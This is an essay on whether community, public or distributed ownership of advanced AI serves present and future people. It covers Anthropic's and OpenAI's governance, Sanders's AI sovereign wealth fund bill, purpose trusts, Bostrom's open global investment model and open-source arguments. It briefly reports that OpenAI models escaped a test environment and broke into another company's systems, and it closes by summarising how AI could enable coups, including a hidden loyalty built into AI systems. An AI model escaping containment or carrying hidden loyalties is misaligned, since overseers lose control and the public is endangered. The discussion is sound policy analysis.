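# Does Community or Distributed Control of Advanced AI Serve Collective and Future Interests?

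## What it means to spread control of AI, and whose interests count

Distributed control of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement in which many people or groups decide what powerful AI systems do. Under community ownership, a closely related idea, the people whom an AI system affects own it or the company that makes it, either directly or through a fund, trust, cooperative or public body. People propose both because they worry that control is concentrated in the few companies that build the most capable systems. One of these companies, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, benefits all of humanity. Many people doubt that so few owners will achieve this, and conclude that ownership or control should be much wider.

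Whether wider control of AI would serve everyone is two questions, because "everyone" includes both the present community and those who will exist later. The community is all the living people an AI system affects, which may be nearly the whole population if the model is used worldwide. Collective interests are the interests of these people taken together. Future interests are those of people, and possibly other minds, who do not yet exist. They cannot vote, buy shares or bargain, so an arrangement that gives every living adult an equal say can still give them none.

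The interests of living people and future people can conflict even when nobody behaves badly. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers who gains if superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, arrives sooner. Almost 1 percent of the people alive die each year. If superintelligence would probably cut the death rate, then each year of delay would probably mean more deaths among people alive today. Someone who gives equal weight to people at all times has much less reason to hurry, and more reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that leaves no future. A fair vote among living people could therefore favour speed, and the voters would have good reasons of their own for choosing it.

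### Profits, votes, possession and values

Calls to spread AI are often vague about what should be spread. When OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for distributing AI broadly instead of leaving it to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). That could mean cheap access to a chatbot or a seat on the company's board. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of democratisation, concerning the use, development, profits and governance of AI, and shows that they can conflict. For example, a public with real power over AI might vote to restrict access to it. For questions about control, a slightly different division is more useful, between the profits from AI, votes over the company that makes it, possession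 of the AI itself, and influence over the values that developers train into it.

Profits are the easiest to spread. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, then subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, and its stake can grow as the company does. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and the shares it holds carry no votes, so recipients get no say over the company. They have no right to the money either, since the fund can choose other recipients.

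A large stake also does not guarantee large payments. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly $1 in grants for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is a little harsh, because the restructuring that gave the foundation its present stake closed only in late October 2025.

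An income right, which is a right to a share of the profits, is different from a control right, which is a right to decide what the AI or its maker does. Ordinary shares carry both, with control exercised through votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes classes of stock that separate the two almost completely.

| Class of stock | Main holders | Income rights | Control rights |
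| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders | Yes | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; the Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
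| E | Employees other than co-founders | None | Votes on a few limited matters |

Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic's stock, according to final prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but that stock gives them no general vote. The founders' single Class F share earns nothing but outvotes everybody else. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also have rights through their contracts, for instance over when the company can draw on their financing.

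Anthropic and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in a stock market listing completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each share carries a vote. Yet the company told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes, as quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Votes can be spread widely without spreading any power, as long as a majority of them is held elsewhere.

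Possession means having the AI itself. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, this way. People who download it can change it without permission, but they get no share of Stability AI's profits and no vote on what the company builds next. Possession can also spread against the owner's wishes. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta limited the parameters of its LLaMA language model to researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them about a week later.

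Open weights give many people a copy of the model, but they do not change who controls the data centres. A copy alone is of limited use because large models need a great deal of computing power to run, and more to improve. Bostrom points out that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computation and data.

Influence over AI models' values has spread least. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, has run pilot "alignment assemblies" to gather public views on AI. Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, proposes expanding them into a regular channel for public input on matters such as risk assessment and the speed of deployment. Such input can inform what a developer trains a model to value, but the developer still decides what to do with it. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory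 AI*, survey research on public involvement in AI and report that most such involvement informs or consults people without giving them control, often after developers have settled the main design. For the largest models, which can cost over a billion dollars to train, they think no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale.

It sometimes makes sense to concentrate one of these things while spreading another. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit from having it, and someone could easily use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Limiting the tool to a few users while making the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them would spread the benefits without spreading the tool itself.

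### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom separates two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. If a small clique owns a perfectly obedient superintelligence, the control problem is solved, but the result could still be a political disaster. Equal ownership by a billion people would help little if the AI pursued a goal that none of them chose.

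Wide ownership addresses the political problem directly, because it changes whose purposes the AI is supposed to serve, but it affects the control problem indirectly at most. At OpenAI, for example, a nonprofit with a public mission appoints the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. In July 2026 OpenAI nevertheless disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission, sees signs that the nonprofit lacks the staff to oversee the company properly. If so, better oversight might have caught the trouble earlier. Owners who care about safety can help indirectly by paying for testing and insisting on delay, but they still need engineers who know how to make a model behave as intended.

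The indirect effect can also be harmful, depending on what is spread. Giving many developers the underlying technology adds competitors, while dividing the votes in one company among more people does not. Bostrom imagines a case in which the safety work on a new AI takes six months after everything else is finished. A developer with a long lead can wait and still be ahead, but one with many close rivals may lose its lead. The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards. A single publicly owned project and a thousand independent developers both count as distributed control, but the first could make the control problem easier to solve and the second could make it harder.

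### What wide ownership corrects, in numbers

Suppose the control problem is solved, so an AI project does exactly what its owners want. The project earns 100 but harms living people by 60 and future people by 80, in the same units. Its total value is 100 − 60 − 80 = −40, so it should not go ahead.

A small group that takes all the profit and bears 1 percent of the harm to living people gains 100 − 0.6 = 99.4, so it approves the project. If all living people owned the project equally, together they would take all the profit and bear all the present harm. They would gain 100 − 60 = 40, so they would approve it too.

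If the harm to living people rises to 120, the small group would still gain 98.8 and approve, but the public would lose 20 and refuse.

| Who decides | Result if harm to the living is 60 | Result if harm to the living is 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small group bearing 1% of that harm | +99.4, approves | +98.8, approves |
| One country bearing 4% of that harm | +97.6, approves | +95.2, approves |
| All living people, owning equally | +40, approves | −20, refuses |
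| Living and future people together | −40, would refuse | −100, would refuse |

In general, owners who take a profit *P* and bear a fraction *h* of the harm *L* to living people gain *P* − *hL*, and approve whenever that is positive. With *P* at 100, the small group (*h* = 0.01) approves until the harm to living people reaches 10,000, while the public (*h* = 1) approves only until it reaches 100. Wide ownership raises *h* to 1, so the owners bear all the harm to living people. The formula leaves out harm to future people, however many owners there are.

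The row for one country matters because most actual proposals for public ownership are national. If a country with 4 percent of the world's people owns the project outright and the harm falls evenly across the world, that country behaves almost exactly like the small group. Even if all its citizens are equal owners, they are only a small part of the community that the project affects.

Income rights without control rights give people limited protection. In the case with harm of 120, suppose the rest of the living receive half the profit while the small group keeps all the votes. The group gains 50 − 1.2 = 48.8 and goes ahead. The payment of 50 reduces everyone else's loss from 118.8 to 68.8, but they would need votes to stop the project.

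Equal votes do not always stop it either, because real harms are rarely spread as evenly as in the example. If 100 people each receive 1 from the profit, but the harm of 120 falls on only 40 of them, at 3 each, the other 60 come out ahead and can win the vote even though the group loses 20 overall.

The example also assumes that owners care only about themselves, which is too pessimistic. In the first version, the public gains 40 and future people lose 80, so living people would refuse if they gave harm to future people more than half the weight they give harm to themselves. A lot therefore depends on how much weight living people actually give the future when they have to sacrifice something for it, and changing how shares are divided won't settle that question.

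### Who holds control in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models available to the public. Google develops its models inside a large listed company. The other two are public benefit corporations, a less common type of company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity", which includes future people, but nobody outside the company's governing bodies can vote on what that requires.

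Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which decides the other three seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement leaves the founders largely in charge indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

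At OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time. It held 26 percent of the equity when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's share of about 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that a special Class N share preserves the foundation's control of the board even if it sells that whole stake. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no votes. Roughly two dozen people, counting Anthropic's founders and trustees and the OpenAI foundation's directors, have the decisive say over who sits on the two companies' boards. Holding that legal power is different from using it, though, and Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who would have the last word on releasing a dangerous model, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in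 *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

There are four main positions on what should replace or improve on this. Advocates of public ownership want the public to hold a large share of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, for example, would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the US government 50 percent of the leading ones. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Advocates of many independent holders want as many people and groups as possible to control powerful AI, so that no person or small group can dominate the rest. Elon Musk made this argument when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. Advocates of few holders answer that a small number of developers can more easily slow down, agree on safeguards and keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Others hold that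 the number of owners matters less than the rules that bind them.

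## The case for giving the public a share in AI companies

In a Senate speech on 1 June 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders argued that the public should own half of the leading AI companies. Developers trained their models on books, songs, computer code, scientific research and social media posts without permission or payment. "The foundation of AI is our collective human intelligence," he said. A handful of very rich people own the result, and they will run it for their own benefit while everyone else lives with the consequences. The people who supplied the knowledge, and whose lives AI will change, should therefore own a large part of these companies and be able to stop them from doing harm.

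This speech conflates a claim to income with a claim to control. AI companies owe the public money if they took something valuable from it, and everyone should have a say in the companies' decisions if those decisions change everyone's life. The political theorist Furendal (2024) examines both claims in *Collective ownership of AI* and finds that they support rather different remedies.

### Payment for common knowledge

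AI companies could pay some contributors individually. Furendal's example is Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist who posted his pictures online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually good training material. Image generators later imitated his style. A licensing scheme could pay artists like Rutkowski without changing who owns the AI companies.

Licensing works badly for everyone else. One person's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing until someone combines them with those of millions of others. People who sell their own data through specialized companies mostly earn between $5 and $15 a month. What people agreed to is also unclear. Programmers began answering each other's questions on the forum Stack Overflow in 2008. The company later sold AI developers access to the answers, citing a clause in its terms of service. Few of the programmers could have foreseen that use.

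Furendal therefore treats training data as a commons that AI companies have fenced off, like shared grazing land. At the end of the 18th century, Thomas Paine argued that people who take land into private ownership owe compensation to everyone who loses access to it. He wanted each person to receive it as a lump sum at 21.

But data is unlike land, because a company that copies the internet leaves it there for the next company. Furendal considers the comparison with a power plant on a stream, whose builders can fairly claim the electricity because the water flows on. Furendal replies that the first AI companies got a web full of human writing, which later ones can't get because AI-generated text has diluted it and AI has undercut the news sites that pay people to write. The reply is only partly convincing. It relies on research suggesting that models get worse when developers train them on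 other models' output, but models have improved a great deal since 2024. The damage to news sites is a better point, because the people who supplied that material lose something.

Even if the commons argument succeeds, it supports less than Sanders wants. Furendal accepts that it establishes only a right to fair compensation. A tax on AI companies that paid for a basic income would satisfy that right without giving the public a vote.

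If AI draws on nearly everything that humans have written, then people in Nigeria and Indonesia have a claim to a share of the wealth it creates, and so do future generations, who would have inherited the same commons. Sanders's bill declares that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but it pays only people in the United States.

Furendal has another reason to prefer shares to taxes. Welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AI replaces many workers, revenue will fall just as more people need help. Governments could tax capital or land instead, but many people regard such taxes as confiscation. If citizens own part of the companies, the payments they receive are dividends, and recipients are harder to dismiss as parasites. This is a reasonable defence of a public fund that buys its shares, but a much weaker defence of a law that takes half of a company's stock without payment,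 because investors would call that confiscation too.

### A say over decisions

Voters have some control over AI companies because they elect the politicians who regulate them, but Furendal doubts that this is enough. Managers still make the important decisions without any authority from the people they affect, and voters can only react afterwards. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is the right way to run a state, it is also the right way to run a firm. On that view, the public should have representatives on the boards of AI companies, or the state should run its own AI company.

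Ownership may add little to what a determined government can already do. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the United States typically owns no stake in its big defence contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, but still controls them closely. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, and can order them to put its contracts first.

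Furendal's best answer is that AI companies may become too powerful to regulate. They can lobby against laws they dislike, or threaten to invest elsewhere, until no government is willing to pass some of them. A company strong enough to block safety laws could block taxes too, so redistributing its profits would not solve the problem. Public owners would have votes inside the company, where the decisions are made. Furendal considers this the most compelling case for collective ownership, ahead of the argument about data and the general argument for workplace democracy.

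But if this is right, companies that powerful could also block a law that took half their shares. According to Roll Call, Sanders already complains that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections gets in the way of talks with AI executives. The argument therefore works best as a reason to act before the companies are that strong. It also assumes that voters really control the state. Furendal concedes that where they don't, a small political elite could abuse "collective" ownership for its own ends.

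### What Sanders's bill would transfer, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires each large AI company to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury holds 50 percent of its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. The company would pay no cash, but anyone who owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent.

The Treasury must receive half of every class of share, so it gets control rights as well as income rights. At Anthropic, for example, it would receive half of the founders' Class F stock as well as half of the ordinary shares. If each class kept its present total vote, the Treasury would have exactly 50 percent of the vote (half of 49.9 percent plus half of 50.1 percent), and the founders would lose their majority. The Treasury would also hold half of the Class T stock, so the company's trustees could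 no longer choose most of the directors alone.

With exactly half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority but could not pass anything on its own. Sanders told the Senate that the government would use its votes, and equal representation on each board, to "block decisions that hurt the public" and to push for better ones. At a company with many small shareholders who never vote, half the votes would in practice give the government full control.

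Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the bill taxes a company again whenever it issues more shares, including shares for its employees, so that the public's half never shrinks. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it public, and it raises another $10 billion by selling new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the public's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion, so the existing private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss of $5 for every $10 raised. AI companies that sell shares to pay for data centres would grow more slowly under this rule, or borrow instead.

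The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing hardware, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Google and other companies with mixed businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI work from everything else.

Sales are an odd test for a bill partly about safety, because a laboratory that sold nothing could build an extremely dangerous system and owe no shares. A developer that released its models as open weights might also stay below the sales threshold, however many people used them.

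A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control and vote the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. One seat would be for labour, and others for people with experience in AI, privacy, fund management or public safety. Members would serve five years. They could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for one in the five years after leaving.

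Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, the majority leader and the Speaker would write all seven lists of candidates for the commission. Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and the bill does require the leaders to consult senior members of both parties on five of them. It also caps any one party at four seats. But if Congress had passed the bill in June 2026, Republican leaders would have chosen the candidates and President Trump would have picked among them. Supporters who imagine the commission restraining AI companies on behalf of workers would have had to rely on those appointees to do it.

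The commission would vote the shares and send as many representatives to each board as its votes allow. The commission and its representatives must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill lets the representatives pursue these goals even at the shareholders' expense, which addresses the objection that public directors would have to put profit first. However, the same clause overrides a company's duty to its own public mission, so a government director at Anthropic could lawfully put worker welfare ahead of "the long-term benefit of humanity". Environmental protection and public safety would help future people to some extent, but none of the five goals requires the commission to consider future people.

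The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This rule protects consumers from a government-run cartel, but it could also undo much of what the bill might achieve for safety. An owner of half of every leading AI company would be well placed to slow them all down at once, so that none lost ground by being careful. A joint delay in releasing new models would probably break the rule, however, so the commission might have to slow one company at a time while the others pulled ahead.

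**Who gets the money.** The fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States. Nobody would have a right to that sum, because the bill authorises Congress to spend the money as it chooses on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing. Texas and New Mexico have mostly used their state funds for education, according to Fortune (2026).

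The fund would also probably lack the money for these payouts. No payout may require it to sell shares, so the cash must come from the companies' dividends. If the public's half of the stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends a year, or 5 percent of their $14 trillion total value, for the public to receive $350 billion. Growing technology companies usually pay out a far smaller share, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies make no profit now. The bill's early benefit would therefore be mostly control, which belongs to the commission, while most of the public waited for income.

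The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and one action, its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. No hearing or vote appears to have followed by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The public appears more supportive of the idea than Congress, with 69 percent in favour in a July 2026 poll. That much support can persuade politicians that the idea is worth taking up. But it is poor evidence of which version people want, because someone who would happily take $1,000 a year may not want seven political appointees voting on the release of new models. A poll of living people also cannot show whether an arrangement is good for future generations.

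### Smaller stakes, and a government that owns what it regulates

OpenAI has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company, and wants other leading developers to give a similar share. Talks were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares might go into Trump accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, or into another vehicle for the public. In June, President Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public", as Columbia Gorge News reported, and Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments.

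The sums would be modest. Asianet Newsable put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so 5 percent would be worth at least $42.5 billion. Each American would get about $125 if the government sold the whole stake and divided the proceeds, or roughly $6 a year at the 5 percent payout in Sanders's bill. If every company covered by that bill gave 5 percent, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person. None of the others had agreed by early July. Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not talked to the White House about it.

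The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody had settled what votes the shares would carry, so it was still unclear whether the public would gain any control. Voting rights might make little difference. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board, so 5 percent of the ordinary votes would not decide who runs the company. Sanders wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no", which OpenAI's offer would not allow.

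Even a small stake could affect how the government regulates AI. Axios notes that the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI's models when deciding whether to limit their release. Sanders's larger plan would extend that interest to every household. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, a safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10 percent would cost each person about $100 a year, and a 10 percent rise would add the same amount. Shareholders have always had a reason to want AI developed quickly, but the officials who can order a delay do not currently share in the profits.

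This could harm future people in particular. A voter who gives up $100 a year to reduce the risk of a disaster in 2100 will probably not live to benefit. Sanders's bill removes one temptation by forbidding the fund to bail out AI companies. But Congress would spend the payouts and also writes the laws on AI, and the bill does not stop it from going easy on the companies that produce the payouts.

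The opposite danger is that a government with a stake becomes too demanding. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that owning shares might let the White House intervene more actively in what AI companies research and sell. It reports that US Steel gave the government a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. It provides hardly any income, and the government got it by using its power as a regulator.

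AI companies have reason to expect similar pressure. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models and lifted them within days. OpenAI suggested its 5 percent stake days after the federal government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want the government as a part-owner partly to insure themselves against regulation. If so, both sides would benefit from the deal, and neither would be defending the public interest in strict and impartial rules.

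Keeping the owner separate from the regulator would reduce these problems. Sanders's commission would partly separate them, since a president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A fund with non-voting shares would make political interference harder, but the financial interest would remain and the public would lose its power to object.

### Purpose trusts

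Another way to keep politicians at a distance is to have no owner. The socialist magazine Jacobin has published a proposal to use purpose trusts for AI. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim, whereas most trusts hold it for particular people, such as someone's children. The trustees must use the property, including any votes that come with shares, to pursue that aim. Nobody can sell the trust or collect its profits as an owner.

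Unlike most of these proposals, a purpose trust can name future generations in its founding document. A national fund pays living citizens, and a share belongs to whoever buys it. Trustees with no dividend to protect would also have less reason to rush AI development.

The drawback is that a trust for a purpose has no beneficiaries who can enforce it. If the trustees of a family trust misbehave, the children can take them to court. Future people cannot, so someone else must have the power to enforce the trust and replace bad trustees. If the trustees choose their own successors, as those at Anthropic do, control passes to a few people who may be wise and public-spirited but whom the public did not choose. Letting the public elect the trustees would fix that, but they would then answer to living voters again.

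### Letting the whole world buy in

Bostrom offers an alternative to Sanders's bill that he calls open global investment. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds, charities and governments everywhere could buy their shares. The host country would still regulate the companies and could order them to halt dangerous work. But it would promise not to nationalise them, force out foreign owners or impose special punitive taxes. These promises are meant to prevent measures much like Sanders's bill. Some data centres would also be in other countries, to make seizure harder.

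Bostrom gives three main reasons for this design. Courts and companies have long experience of protecting shareholders' property, whereas a new world body for AI would have to invent its rules under great pressure. A foreign government that owns part of an American AI company has a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The world is already fairly close to this arrangement, so it could work even if AGI arrives soon. He intends the design only for the period before full superintelligence.

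Since Bostrom wrote, Anthropic's stock market listing has brought the world closer to his proposal on sharing income but hardly at all on sharing control, because the founders still outvote everyone else. Bostrom would also allow unequal votes. In his illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and founders or other key parties might get those with the most votes, though he thinks votes should ideally be spread widely.

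Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the American public. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American project would exclude the other 95.8 percent. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is based on a curve that shows, for each fraction of the world's people counted from the smallest owner up, what fraction of the total they own together. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. For an American project, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people, who own nothing, then rises in a straight line to 1 because Americans own equal amounts. The area is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 1 − 0.042 =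 0.958, or about 0.96. In general, if a fraction *p* of the world shares something equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*.

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, which is slightly more equal. Other cases are easy to add using the formula and rough population figures.

| Who owns the project | Share of world population | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
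| Everyone, equally | 100% | 0 |
| All Indians, equally | about 18% | 0.82 |
| All Americans and EU citizens, equally | just under 10% | 0.90 |
| The world's shareholders, as unequally as now | – | 0.90–0.92 (Bostrom's estimate) |
| All Americans, equally | 4.2% | 0.96 |

By this measure, an American project falls short because America's population is too small. A project owned equally by all Indians would easily beat open global investment, and one shared between Americans and Europeans would roughly match it. Bostrom's comparison is a good objection to the claim that American public ownership would be ownership by humanity, but a weak one to public ownership by a larger group of countries. He doubts, however, that those countries could agree on such an arrangement in time.

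The estimate for shareholders is also uncertain. Nobody has measured world share ownership precisely, so Bostrom starts from the coefficient for all wealth, about 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. He may not have raised it enough. If a fifth of the world's people own any shares, and the coefficient among those owners is 0.8, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.96, the same as for the American project.

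Bostrom adds that governments would tax the profits and spend the money on many people who own no shares, which would widen his model's advantage. This is plausible for income, but taxation would not give those people votes in the companies. The coefficient for share ownership describes control only if every share carries equal votes, and at Anthropic the votes are far from equal.

Another defect of giving votes in proportion to wealth is that someone with a thousand times the average stake collects a thousand times the average profit but does not suffer a thousand times the average harm. The largest owners are therefore much like the small group in the earlier example, which approved a project that was bad for almost everyone else. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would have even less under an American government project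 or a privately held company, and that charities and governments could buy shares for them. But someone would have to pay for the shares. Anthropic and its early investors sold about one share for every seven people on Earth, at $83 each, which is around a month's income for many people in the poorest countries.

These figures exclude people not yet born. At present birth rates, about 130 billion more people will be born over the next thousand years. If we counted them as owning nothing, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.94 even if everyone now living owned an equal share.

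## The case for many independent holders of AI

Giving the public shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would change who profits from their AI, and perhaps who votes on it, but a few companies would still hold the AI. Advocates of many independent holders see that as the main danger, and want many people, firms, universities and governments to have powerful AI of their own. Some would make AI open source, publishing a system's design so that anyone can study, run and change it. Others prefer a decentralised network, in which thousands of separately owned computers run an AI together so that nobody can take it over by seizing one building.

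### From open source to defensive acceleration

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early version of the argument in the late 2000s, writing in *Open Source AI* that a small group might use AI to rule everyone else. He argues that people who design and pay for superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and will be tempted to serve themselves. His remedy is to make them work in the open, as is usual for politicians and company directors. He rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose designs governments keep secret. In his view, an elite has reason not to use its bombs, because it would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy, while using AI selfishly would only make it more powerful.

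Hibbard did not want AI development to be uncontrolled. He expected democratic governments, which have more resources than anyone else, to develop advanced AI first, with an open design. Instead, private companies are ahead and keep their best designs secret.

The AI researchers Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, add that secrecy is poor protection. Outsiders can seize a secret project, its leaders can become corrupt, or a member can defect. Goertzel and Pitt accept that terrorists could copy an open project, but note that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, mostly because they lacked engineering skill. This is less reassuring now that AI can do the engineering. Goertzel and Pitt lean towards openness but call neither openness nor secrecy a panacea.

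Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI. In a December 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, he said that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Levy asked whether this would also arm villains. Altman, then Musk's co-chair, answered that most people are good, so the many AIs working for them would restrain the few working for criminals. OpenAI now does not release the parameters of its strongest models.

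Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Where defence is easy, small groups can stay independent without a powerful protector, as the Swiss did in their mountains. Buterin was less sure that a balance among many rival AIs would last. Ethereum's developers had tried to stop any one program from running most of their network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it.

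### Finding errors and checking rivals

Open publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt cite Linus's law, a programmers' saying that all bugs are shallow if enough people look. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself, so he thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to search its design for flaws.

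This works less well for modern AI than for ordinary software, because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Reviewers learn more if they can also see how the developer trained the model. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a project that releases much more than most open-weight developers do. It publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and lets anyone watch its largest model train. The team also published a prediction of the model's test score in advance, so outsiders could check how well the team understood its own methods.

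Having many possible reviewers doesn't guarantee that anyone looks. The Heartbleed bug went unreported for about two years in OpenSSL, open-source code that protected much of the web's traffic. And when someone does find a flaw in a model, the developer can publish a better version but can't make people stop using the copies they have already downloaded.

Many holders could also police one another. Hibbard expected "good guy" AIs to work to stop "bad guy" AIs. For that to work, the defenders' AIs must be roughly as capable as the attackers', and defence must be feasible. A thousand competent AIs can watch a bank's computers for intruders, but they can do much less about a virus that has already spread through a city. Buterin wants better vaccines and air filters for this reason.

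Independent developers would also give their AIs different values. If the whole world used one company's model, any moral mistake in its training would reach everyone, and people who disagreed would have no alternative. With many developers, a religious community and a trade union could each use an AI closer to its own outlook. But this variety would reflect the views of whoever can afford to train or retrain an AI now. Future people would benefit only if this variety kept open options that a single developer would have closed.

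### Seizing power without soldiers

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people could seize and hold a country without persuading anyone else.

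The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty, which would carry over into the systems an army later buys. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

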